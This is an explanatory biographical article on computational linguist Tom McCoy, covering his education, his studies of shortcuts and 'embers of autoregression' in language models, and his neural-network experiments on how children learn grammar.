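# R. Thomas McCoy: Career and Research on Language, Minds and Neural Networks

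## From Yale to Johns Hopkins, Princeton and back to Yale

R. Thomas McCoy, who goes by Tom, is an American computational linguist and cognitive scientist. Since January 2024 he has been an assistant professor of linguistics at Yale University, with a secondary appointment in computer science. Computational linguistics uses computers to study language and to build software that handles it. Cognitive science is the study of the mind, drawing on fields such as psychology, linguistics, computer science and philosophy. In much of his research, McCoy studies what the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT have learned about language, and whether this helps explain how people learn it.

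### Linguistics olympiads

McCoy found the subject through a school contest, the North American Computational Linguistics Open Competition (NACLO, in which the O formerly stood for Olympiad). Each puzzle gives students a little data from a language they almost certainly do not know, and they must work out the rules. One puzzle uses Warlpiri, a language that about 3,000 people speak in central Australia. Students see a few sentences with English translations and must then translate new ones.

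In 2013 more than 1,700 students entered, and the best went on to the International Linguistics Olympiad in Manchester, England. According to the University of Michigan's *Dragomir Radev Coaches High School Linguists in Competition at International Linguistics Olympiad* (2013), the individual contest was a six-hour test with problems on Yidini, Tundra Yukaghir, Pirahã and Muna, plus one on brain imaging. McCoy won a bronze medal. The team problem involved an ancient variant of Georgian, and one of the two American teams won. Beneviat (2025) reported in *North Allegheny senior scores silver in international linguistics competition* that McCoy, who had just finished high school in western Pennsylvania, was on the winning team.

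McCoy has stayed involved with NACLO. NACLO (2016) named him as an assistant coach of that year's teams, and NACLO (2023) credited him with editing the contest booklet and writing one of its problems. By 2025 he was on the four-person executive committee. According to his January 2026 CV, he has written 25 problems for NACLO. A problem he wrote for the 2022 international olympiad was the contestants' favourite of the five. In Scientific American's *Can you solve these language puzzles?*, McCoy says "I owe my career to NACLO", because without it he would have heard of the field too late to join it.

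### Yale, 2013–2017

McCoy earned a BA in linguistics at Yale under Robert Frank, who uses mathematical and computational tools to study syntax, the way words combine into sentences. Frank gave him precise grammatical questions to test on machines, and the two have written papers together ever since. Their first paper, in 2017, used neural networks for parsing, which means working out a sentence's grammatical structure by computer.

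A neural network is made up of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes a new number on. To train a network, researchers show it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the network may do the task well, though nobody has written any rules into it.

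Such a network represents everything as vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A vector can also be seen as a point in space, with each number as a coordinate. A word goes in as a vector, and a sentence may become a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The individual numbers may mean nothing to a human reader. The useful information is often in the geometry, such as which words are near each other. One of the 2017 papers was about finding vectors that capture the grammatical relations between "supertags", labels that describe how a word can fit into a sentence. McCoy has continued to study what grammatical information vectors can hold.

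On graduating, he received Yale's Alpheus Henry Snow Prize. The faculty give it to the senior who has done most to inspire classmates with an admiration for scholarship, and they consider character and personality as well as intellectual achievement (Dwight Hall, 2026).

### Johns Hopkins, 2017–2022

McCoy did his doctorate in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins University with two advisers, Tal Linzen and Paul Smolensky, whose interests were rather different.

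Linzen, who has since moved to New York University, runs the Computation and Psycholinguistics Lab, which studies language with computational models and experiments on people. This influenced how McCoy tests machines, which is much like how experimental psychologists study people. The usual method is to split a collection of examples at random, train a system on one part and test it on the other. In his research overview, McCoy objects that a system can pass such a test with shallow tricks that work on common kinds of sentence and fail on rare ones. He prefers to guess which trick a system might be using, then write sentences on which the trick and real grammatical competence give different answers.

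These tests measure generalization, meaning how a learner handles cases unlike those it was trained on. McCoy's example is an invented adjective. Someone who hears "the hat is molistic" knows at once that "the molistic hat" is also good English, without having heard the word in that position. But people don't extend every pattern this way. Most English speakers find "the asleep baby" strange, even though they have heard "the baby is asleep".

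Many different rules fit any finite set of sentences, so examples alone cannot determine which rule a learner adopts. Researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization over another when the data fit both. In a person, it might be an inborn expectation about grammar or a more general preference for simple rules. In a network, it might come from how the units are connected or from the weights at the start of training. Inductive bias matters for language because children learn from so little data. McCoy estimates that people need about fifty million words, while the AI systems of the time needed hundreds of billions and recent systems train on far more.

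Smolensky brought McCoy into an older debate about whether thought requires symbols. A symbolic structure consists of discrete elements in definite positions. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trace the use of such structures to describe language and reasoning back to Pāṇini's grammar, around 500 BCE, and Aristotle's logic. Linguists still draw a sentence as a tree with words at the tips of its branches. Symbolic structures are attractive because they can represent differences in order. Any account of arithmetic has to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4, for example, which contain the same elements in different positions. A neural network's vector for a sentence, which might begin 0.15, 0.30, −0.02, has no visible elements or positions.

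In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made this into a famous objection to neural networks as models of the mind. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". If the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts, anyone with one ability will also have the other. But nothing in a network's design ensures this, so a network could in principle learn one sentence and fail on the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that a network could explain the mind only as the hardware that runs a symbolic system. Their opponents, the connectionists, thought that symbolic rules were at best a rough description of what networks and brains do.

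The objection is about guarantees, though, so it leaves open what a network might learn to do through training, and whether vectors can hold symbolic structure at all. In 1990 Smolensky showed that they can, with a mathematical method for encoding a symbolic structure in a vector and recovering it. In his dissertation, *Implicit Compositional Structure in the Vector Representations of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy looked for the same structure in networks that nobody had designed to use this method. Networks now do so well at language, mathematics and programming that few people still ask whether they can handle such domains. The debate has shifted to the harder question of how they do it, and whether symbols are involved.

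The dissertation won McCoy a Robert J. Glushko Dissertation Prize in 2024, two years after he finished it. The Cognitive Science Society and the Glushko-Samuelson Foundation give these prizes each year to several new PhDs whose dissertations matter to more than one field within cognitive science. In the Cognitive Science Society's *2024 Glushko Dissertation Award Winners* (2024), McCoy explains that he chose a doctorate in cognitive science because the parts of linguistics he liked best touched on questions about the mind.

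McCoy received two other honours during his Hopkins years. From 2018 to 2021 he held a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation, which supports promising researchers early in their graduate training. His project was to assess how well computational models make linguistic generalizations. In 2019 he shared the best paper award at *SEM, a conference on computational approaches to meaning. The winning paper examined what different training tasks teach a network about function words, which are grammatical words such as prepositions. Najoung Kim was the first of its twelve authors, who also included Linzen.

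During the doctorate, McCoy spent a summer as a research intern at Microsoft under Asli Celikyilmaz, who works on natural language processing. This was most likely in 2021, since McCoy's homepage as a doctoral student lists a preprint from November 2021 and mentions the internship as "last summer". McCoy wrote the preprint, which is about how much language models copy from their training text, with Celikyilmaz, Jianfeng Gao of Microsoft and McCoy's two advisers.

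### Princeton, 2022–2023

McCoy then went to Princeton University as a postdoctoral fellow in computer science under Thomas Griffiths. The two had already worked together on *Universal linguistic inductive biases via meta-learning* (McCoy, Grant and colleagues, 2020), a five-author paper on which inductive biases could account for the way people acquire languages. A second National Science Foundation award, a postdoctoral research fellowship in the social and behavioural sciences, paid for McCoy to pursue the same question.

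Griffiths is known for Bayesian models of thinking. In such a model a learner has a set of hypotheses, for instance several possible grammars, and gives each a probability before seeing any evidence. This starting probability is the prior. The learner then revises it by Bayes' rule:

P(hypothesis | data) ∝ P(data | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

The first term on the right measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and the second is the prior. When two grammars predict the data equally well, the choice between them depends only on the prior, so the prior acts as an inductive bias that a researcher can state exactly. A prior that favours the kinds of rule found in human languages lets the learner settle on a grammar after a few examples.

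In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) observe that earlier models that explain rapid learning in controlled settings are usually too restrictive to handle natural text. Neural networks handle it easily but tend to need enormous amounts of it. To address this, McCoy and Griffiths use prior distillation, which transfers the bias of a Bayesian model into a neural network. They released a first version of the paper in 2023, while McCoy was still at Princeton.

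OpenAI released ChatGPT in McCoy's first autumn there, and large language models (LLMs) took up a growing share of his attention. An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that takes in text and produces text. Its main training task is autoregression, or next-word prediction. The network sees the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are "tokens", which can be pieces of words.) Training then adjusts the weights so that the word which actually followed becomes more probable. Multiplying the successive predictions gives a probability for a whole text:

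P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

To write, the model picks a word from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually later add other kinds of training to make the model follow instructions or work through problems in steps.

In 2023, people argued loudly about whether large language models (LLMs) merely imitate text or have acquired something deeper. McCoy, Griffiths and three Princeton colleagues joined the debate that September with "Embers of Autoregression", which traces some of the odd failures of LLMs to their training to predict the next word. The approach owes a good deal to Griffiths, who likes to explain the mind by starting with the problem it has to solve.

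### Yale since 2024

McCoy returned to Yale in January 2024. He holds posts in linguistics and computer science and is affiliated with the Wu Tsai Institute, Yale's centre for research on human cognition. His first courses were Language and Computation and, in 2025, Computational Psycholinguistics, on computer models of how people process language. As an undergraduate he helped run a reading group named Computational Linguistics at Yale, or CLAY. A research group of that name now meets weekly. In his advertisement for postdoctoral researchers, McCoy encourages newcomers to attend the meetings and discourages applications from people who are interested in artificial intelligence but not in linguistics.

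As of January 2026, McCoy was advising four doctoral students. Enyan Zhang, Herbert Zhou and Miranda Zhu started with him in 2024, with Frank, McCoy's first adviser, co-advising Zhou and Zhu. Kaya Stechly followed in 2025, co-advised by Tyler Brooke-Wilson. McCoy had been supervising younger researchers since he was a student himself, and several of his better-known papers came from this work. Junghyun Min, Michael Lepori and Aditya Yedetore worked with him and Linzen at Hopkins, and Akshara Prabhakar and Ioana Marinescu worked with him and Griffiths at Princeton.

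In December 2024 McCoy debated Sébastien Bubeck at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, under the title "Sparks vs. Embers". The title contrasted McCoy's metaphor of embers with one from a 2023 paper led by Bubeck, which reported "sparks" of general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4.

McCoy has also had a second, less clear connection with Microsoft. According to the first footnote of the 2026 paper on symbolic structure, he was affiliated "with Princeton or with Yale and Microsoft" for parts of the project. The project began when all four authors were at Johns Hopkins, so the joint affiliation with Yale must date from 2024 or later and cannot be the student internship. The footnote gives no job title or dates, and his CV of 13 January 2026 lists no Microsoft post under employment. Either the role was something like a visiting or consulting position, which he did not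 count as a job, or it began after that date. Two of his co-authors have closer ties to the company. Smolensky was already at both Microsoft Research and Hopkins when the project began, and Paul Soulos, a former student of McCoy and Smolensky, now works at Microsoft.

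## Testing what language models get wrong

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

As a doctoral student, McCoy tested neural networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), meaning that the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. By 2019 networks scored well on MNLI, a standard collection of such pairs, but their scores did not show how they had reached their answers.

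For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". A network might label this pair correctly by identifying who paid whom, or by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. The two strategies give different labels when the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge", which has the same words but does not entail that the actor paid anyone.

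In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), McCoy, Brown University computer scientist Ellie Pavlick and Linzen built HANS, a test set of 30,000 pairs, to expose three shortcuts of this kind. The shortcut gives the wrong answer in half of the pairs.

- **Lexical overlap:** the premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor was paid by the actor" to entail "The doctor paid the actor".
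- **Subsequence:** the premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly takes "The doctor near the actor danced" to entail "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** the premise entails any complete grammatical unit inside it. This wrongly takes "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to entail "The artist slept".

Training on MNLI does little to discourage these shortcuts. Its training set has 2,158 pairs that fit the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis, so a network could classify them correctly with a separate rule about negation and keep the shortcut.

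McCoy and his co-authors trained four systems on MNLI, including BERT, a Google network that was then among the best available. All four were nearly perfect on the HANS pairs where the shortcuts work. On the others they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 39% on one type of lexical overlap pair ("The actor and the doctor saw the artist", "The actor saw the doctor"), but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. A score so far below chance suggests that BERT consistently followed a wrong rule. Much of the problem seems to come from the training data, since BERT did well on other tests that require telling subjects from objects, and adding HANS-like examples to the training set reduced the errors.

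But the 0% came from a single trained copy of BERT. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies on MNLI. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer and the random order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on the subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

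*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a pattern that Juneja and colleagues later found in this variation. The possible settings of a network's weights can be thought of as places in a landscape, where height is the network's error and training moves downhill. The copies that handled word order fairly well had ended up in one valley, and the copies that ignored it in another. The two valleys are about equally deep, so both groups get similar scores on the ordinary test.

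A language model can also produce good sentences without much grammatical competence by copying them. The preprint from McCoy's Microsoft internship, published as a journal article in 2023, introduced RAVEN, a set of analyses that measure how much of a model's text is new. The models' text was less novel than human writing in small-scale structure, such as pairs of grammatically linked words, but at least as novel in overall sentence structure. However, the models occasionally copied passages of more than 1,000 words from the training data.

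### Embers of autoregression

HANS checks for three shortcuts in one task, but people can give an LLM almost any task, and nobody can test them all. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues proposed choosing tests based on the problem the system was trained to solve. They called this the teleological approach, after the Greek *telos*, or goal. PNAS published the paper in 2024.

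The approach is common in biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and must find them again months later, so one would expect them to have good spatial memory. They do in fact beat scrub jays, related birds that depend less on buried seeds, at spatial memory tasks. For an LLM, the problem is to predict the next word of Internet text using a neural network. McCoy and his co-authors drew three predictions from this:

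- LLMs will do better on common tasks than on rare ones that are no more complex.
- They will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text.
- They will sometimes do better when the input is a likely piece of text, but this effect will be weaker.

The predictions are meant to hold even when probability should make no difference, as in a shift cipher. The writer encodes a message by moving every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, and the reader decodes it by moving them back. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "Iqxx". Someone who can decode one can decode the other, but the shift of 13 is over 100 times as common online because people on Internet forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle hints.

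GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence with a shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning," but when the same sentence had a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." Across all 25 possible shifts, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% on the rest. These three shifts are also the most common online. (Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, which many tutorials repeat.) The amount of counting can't explain the results, because GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2 and 76% with a shift of 3.

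The argument about likely answers uses Bayes' rule. An LLM has to find the output that is most probable given the input, where

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

In a cipher, only one output fits the input, so the first term on the right should determine the answer. But a network learns that term imperfectly, so several outputs remain plausible. The second term, how likely the output is as a piece of text, can then lead the network to a wrong answer. McCoy and his co-authors do not claim that an LLM carries out this calculation, only that its errors should look as if it did.

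To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They replaced some words to get less likely sentences ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?") and then shuffled the words to get very unlikely ones. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks in all, including sorting, counting and translation into Pig Latin, which moves the first consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Most of the tasks have a simple procedure that works equally well on every input. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

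| Task | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift of 13 | Likely sentence: 51% | Unlikely sentence: 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | Likely sentence: 97% | Unlikely sentence: 53% |
| Decoding Pig Latin | Likely sentence: 83% | Unlikely sentence: 28% |
| Forming an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
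| Applying a formula | (9/5)x + 32: 33% | (7/5)x + 31: 0% |

The first formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the second has no particular use. Sorting also provides a useful check, because web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse but mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in either direction, scoring 82% and 80%.

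GPT-4's mistakes also support the explanation. When the correct answer included the phrase "a bridge of their owl", GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl". In a sentence about a plan to collaborate with otters, it changed "otters" to "others". With a shift of 10, which it could hardly decode, it sometimes produced famous lines unrelated to the input, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be".

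The effect of the input was indeed weaker. When encoding sentences with a shift of 13, GPT-4 was correct 21% of the time for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones, and on several other tasks the input made no significant difference. The input mattered a lot for birthdays, where GPT-4 scored 99% for the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% for the least mentioned. No procedure can work out a birthday from a name, so the model must learn the date in training.

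McCoy and his colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the difficulty of fifteen questions it had just got wrong, on a scale from 1 to 10. It rated all fifteen a 1, so its ratings gave users no warning of its errors. The researchers advised caution in using LLMs for rare tasks or tasks where the right answer may be an unlikely piece of text.

### Better prompts and more training

McCoy and colleagues mostly just asked for an answer, although LLMs often do better when a prompt encourages them to work in steps. This might seem unfair, but they replied that they never said LLMs couldn't do these tasks, only that some cases are harder than others. A better prompt may help with both the easier and harder cases and leave the gap between them. Processing tokens instead of letters might also handicap LLMs on ciphers, but GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words, so it had the information it needed.

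They found some evidence for this in 2023, and Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy examined it closely in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024). In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter strings, testing every shift from 1 to 25. GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts without the steps, but averaged 32% when it decoded one letter at a time. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic.

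They then compared the errors with those that different kinds of reasoning would produce. A system that followed the rule exactly would always be right. One that sometimes slipped while counting would do worse on longer shifts. Because shifting 25 places backward is the same as shifting 1 forward, a shift of n requires counting only the smaller of n and 26 − n places, so 13 should be the hardest. A system that relied on memory would do best at 13, the shift it had seen most often.

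GPT-4 showed signs of both. Its accuracy fell as the counting got longer, except for a spike at a shift of 13. It also did better when the answer was a more likely string. With a shift of 13, it got 70% of common words such as "mariner" right and 26% of nonsense strings such as "xcbrouw".

In 55 of the 70 correct answers for common words, the letters in GPT-4's steps did not spell the answer. If the steps gave S, T, A, Z, for example, it might still answer "STAY". This corrects mistakes in the steps when the answer is a real word, but introduces one when the answer really is "STAZ". The steps still helped, because when the researchers told GPT-4 to write asterisks in place of the decoded letters, its accuracy fell to about what it had been without any steps. They concluded that the model combined memorization with a noisy, probabilistic form of genuine reasoning.

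A more serious objection is that the later stages of training might matter too. In 2023 McCoy and his co-authors accepted that a full analysis should include GPT-4's training in following instructions, but guessed that this mattered less because it was much shorter. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to solve problems through a long chain of thought. If the gaps came from next-word prediction, this training might have removed them.

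In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the earlier tests with a preview version of o1. The model did much better, especially on rare tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from second letters 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% for GPT-4. But its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely. On all four tasks where the researchers varied the likelihood of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens of hidden reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

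The gap between common and rare tasks seemed to disappear with o1, but the tests may have been too easy to show a difference, since it scored close to 100% on both. The researchers then made the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort lists in which every word began with "i", it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. On ciphers, it handled shifts of 13 and 12 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did worse with 12 when the answer was an unlikely one. Even where accuracy was equal, o1 used far more tokens for the rare version of the cipher and acronym tasks, though not for the other three pairs of tasks.

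This is good evidence that training for reasoning shrinks the gaps without necessarily closing them, but weaker evidence about what causes them. OpenAI has not published the details of o1's training, so the researchers could only infer that it probably included a lot of next-word prediction. They also could not retrain o1 without next-word prediction to see whether the gaps disappeared. Shunyu Yao, a co-author, had joined OpenAI by then but took no part in the speculation about how o1 works.

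### Are people any different?

People also make fewer mistakes on familiar tasks and read likely sentences more easily. Many people take "The mother gave the candle the daughter" to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues discuss this example and expect that people would also turn "owl" into "own".

They nevertheless suspect that people depend less on probability, since someone who has learned to decode a shift of 13 can apply the same method to a shift of 12. This is plausible, but they did not give the tasks to people, and they say a firm conclusion would require doing so. They advise working out what a model is like from its training first and comparing it with people afterwards. A test designed for people mostly catches the mistakes people make, and might miss a mistake that only an LLM would make.

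### Insight and brute force

Like HANS, *Creativity or Brute Force?* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examined how a system gets its right answers. McCoy was the last of its ten authors. The team collected 242 mathematical and 236 logical brainteasers from among the hardest in each category on a puzzle website, and tested seven models on them. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 79.6% on the mathematical puzzles and 68.4% on the logical ones. On the fifty hardest of each, it scored 66% and 50%.

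One puzzle illustrates this kind of insight. The solver must find a six-digit number. A long-winded clue describes six rearrangements of the number's digits and gives information about their sum. The rearrangements turn out to be the six rotations of the number, so each digit appears once in every position, and the sum must be 111,111 times the sum of the digits. For 416723, the digits add up to 23 and the rotations to 2,555,553. The human solution starts from this clue and quickly rules out most numbers. o3 left the clue until last, then wrote out the rotations and added them up.

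All the models used brute force on some puzzles that people had solved without it, though the stronger models did so less often. Prompts that discouraged brute force helped a little, as did hints. The authors suggest that training may be partly responsible, since it rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it. This explanation is also teleological, but it concerns a different kind of training.

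The models were also easy to mislead. The researchers took 14 puzzles that o3 had got wrong and told the models to "correct" the human solution using o3's. Most of the time the models accepted that the correct solution was the faulty one. The sample is small, and a wider problem is that o3 graded the answers and judged which solutions used brute force, including its own. The researchers checked 20 of its grades for each set of answers and found no errors, but this is less reassuring about its judgments of brute force, which is a vaguer category.

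### Sparks, embers and newer models

The gap between likely and unlikely answers is also the background to McCoy's 2024 debate with Bubeck. Bubeck's "sparks" paper points to the range of tasks that GPT-4 could do, but its section on the model's limits attributes some planning failures to predicting one word at a time. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that section and allow that LLMs may show such sparks, but they argue that researchers pay too little attention to next-word prediction when they choose what to test. Researchers who start from abilities that matter in people will tend to find what LLMs and people have in common.

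The two papers are more compatible than the title "Sparks vs. Embers" suggests. One can believe that GPT-4 had remarkably general abilities and that it was less reliable when the right answer was an unlikely string of words. In a note on ethics, Prabhakar and colleagues, including McCoy, warn that overestimating LLMs adds to hype, while underestimating them may lead researchers to neglect potential harms.

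Models released since these studies can do far more with ciphers than shift letters. In September 2026, Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026) quoted an account of how OpenAI's model broke a message encrypted with the German cipher machine that had resisted earlier attempts. A user had asked only whether it could break any of the unsolved messages on a website. The model picked a promising one, guessed that it contained the place name "Rosenow" twice, and wrote software to search for the key. A month later, The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reported that the same model had solved a coded letter written on Napoleon's orders in 1809 in six hours.

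These problems are much harder than the ones GPT-4 failed, and they clearly show that general-purpose models can now work with ciphers. They do not show whether the gap has closed. A wartime message is meaningful text, so a preference for likely sentences helps the codebreaker. In the Enigma case, the model also used a program for the repetitive work, and a program applies a rule the same way no matter how unlikely the result is. McCoy and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that running code might be one way to avoid the problem.

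To find out whether the gap persists in a model like GPT-6 Astra, one would have to stop it from running code and test it on messages with both likely and unlikely answers. The messages would also need to be long or complicated enough for the model to make some mistakes, since otherwise its accuracy would be perfect on both kinds.

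## Training networks to study how language is learned

With a small network, researchers can run experiments that nobody outside OpenAI could run on o1, such as retraining it without next-word prediction to see what changes. They choose every sentence the network learns from and every part of its design, and they can train hundreds of copies to average out the effects of chance. If two groups of networks are trained on the same sentences and differ in one component, that component must explain any consistent difference in what they learn. McCoy has used this method since early in the doctorate, starting with one of the best-known arguments in linguistics.

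### Which auxiliary moves?

English speakers turn "My walrus can giggle" into a question by moving the auxiliary verb "can" to the front: "Can my walrus giggle?" A child who hears this could conclude that the first auxiliary in the sentence moves, or that the auxiliary of the main verb moves. Here the two rules give the same question. They differ for "My walrus that will eat can giggle":

- **First auxiliary (linear rule):** "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?"
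- **Main auxiliary (hierarchical rule):** "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?"

The linear rule depends only on word order, while the hierarchical rule also requires knowing that "that will eat" is a unit inside the subject.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children may never hear the complex questions that would show them which rule is right. They learn the hierarchical rule anyway, so Chomsky concluded that they must be born expecting grammatical rules to depend on structure. This is called the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Some critics reply that children do hear such questions. Others reply that the other sentences children hear contain enough indirect evidence of structure. A neural network with no built-in expectation of structure is a good way to test this second reply.

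In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks on 120,000 sentences from a tiny artificial version of English. The networks learned to repeat statements and turn them into questions, but their training included no questions made from sentences like the one about the hungry walrus. The researchers tried three kinds of recurrent unit, the component that updates a network's memory after each word: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They tested each with and without attention, which lets a network use information from earlier steps of processing the input as it produces the output.

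The networks rarely got every word of a new question right, so the researchers looked at which auxiliary they put first. Only the GRU with attention strongly favoured the main auxiliary. Without attention, the GRU almost always chose the first auxiliary in the original sentence, as did most of the LSTMs. The SRNs showed little preference and often produced an auxiliary that was not in the sentence. All six designs chose the main auxiliary more often when the training sentences also showed verbs agreeing with their subjects, a further clue to structure. McCoy and colleagues suggested that clues in the language and accidental biases in a network's design might together be enough to produce the hierarchical rule.

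Their follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020), weakened that suggestion. It added a second task, changing verbs from past to present. "My zebra by the yaks swam" should become "swims", because the subject is "zebra", but a network that matches the verb to the nearest noun will produce "swim". Every network that read sentences word by word followed the nearest noun, including those that had chosen the main auxiliary in questions, so their success with questions did not come from a general bias toward structure.

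Another kind of network, which followed each sentence's syntactic tree to combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, did well on both tasks. To find out why, the researchers separated the tree-shaped design from the information in the trees. They gave one ordinary network brackets marking the correct phrases, and gave one tree-shaped network trees that always branched to the right, whatever the grammar. The table shows how often a typical network of each kind followed the hierarchical rule.

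| Network | Questions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 1% | 4% |
| Word by word, with brackets | 35% | 0% |
| Tree-shaped, wrong trees | 5% | 7% |
| Tree-shaped, correct trees | 99% | 94% |

The tree-shaped design gave the network an inductive bias but did not force this result. When the training data clearly supported a linear rule, the network learned it just as well as it learned a hierarchical one. But the researchers had supplied the correct trees, which children are not given, so the experiment leaves open how children find them. McCoy and colleagues mention that children might have innate knowledge of likely trees, or might use clues from intonation or meaning.

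### Learning from speech to children

Real speech contains more varied evidence than a 75-word artificial language. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen, Frank and McCoy trained LSTMs and Transformers (the design behind today's LLMs) on transcripts from CHILDES, a database of conversations with children. They removed the children's own words, leaving about 8.5 million words spoken by adults. American children hear roughly 10 to 33 million words by the age of three, so the amount was realistic, if a little low.

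Both kinds of network became good at predicting the next word. The researchers then tested which of six possible questions a network gave the highest probability for sentences such as "The dog who has seen a boy did try". The correct form, "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?", was the second least common choice. The most common was "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which puts the first auxiliary at the front but deletes the main auxiliary. More than 70% of the time, the networks chose a question that depended at least partly on linear order.

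In a second experiment, the networks were trained to turn statements into questions, using almost 11,000 pairs based on real questions from the transcripts. On similar questions, they nearly always got the first word right. On sentences where the two rules differ, they followed the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one, and sometimes followed neither. With certain pairs of auxiliaries, a network usually put the same one first, wherever it stood in the statement.

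These results show that a learner can be good at predicting speech to children without arriving at the right rule. They leave open whether the learner needs a bias towards hierarchy in particular, or whether some other general-purpose learner would succeed. Yedetore and colleagues lean towards the need for a hierarchical bias, because LSTMs and Transformers are the best general-purpose learners at modelling text. That is a reasonable guess, but a system that predicts text well is not necessarily good at drawing conclusions from sparse evidence.

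The networks also learned only from words. Children hear intonation, see what people are talking about and take part in conversation, any of which might help them work out how sentences are structured. Children's task is harder in one respect, because they must first divide a stream of sound into words. The networks' failure therefore suggests that children have something these networks lacked, but it does not show whether that is innate. Success would not be conclusive either, because a network might pass the test using a shortcut the researchers had not anticipated.

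### Prior distillation

If a network needs stronger biases, one option is to build them into its design, as with the tree-shaped network. Prior distillation puts them into the starting weights instead. It uses meta-learning, which means training a network on many learning problems so that it learns new ones of the same kind quickly. The steps are:

1. Choose a model that gives every possible language a probability, with higher probabilities for the kinds of language the learner should expect.
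2. Pick a language at random according to those probabilities, and generate a training set and a test set from it.
3. Copy the network, train the copy on the training set, and measure its errors on the test set.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy, given the same training, would make fewer errors.
5. Repeat with thousands of languages, keep the resulting weights, and use them as the starting point for learning a new language.

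If the copy takes only one training step, steps 3 and 4 amount to

θ′ = θ − α∇L_train(θ)

θ ← θ − β∇L_test(θ′)

Here θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the copy's weights after training. L is the error, α and β set the size of the adjustments, and ∇ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. The second ∇ is taken with respect to θ, so the procedure adjusts the original weights to reduce the network's error after training, regardless of its error before training.

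McCoy, Griffiths and their colleagues first tried this in their 2020 paper on syllables. They started from Optimality Theory, which Smolensky developed with the linguist Alan Prince. In this theory, all languages share the same constraints, such as a preference for syllables that begin with a consonant, but differ in which constraints take priority. In a commentary, *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026), McCoy reports that the network learned a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It also worked on words longer than any in its training data.

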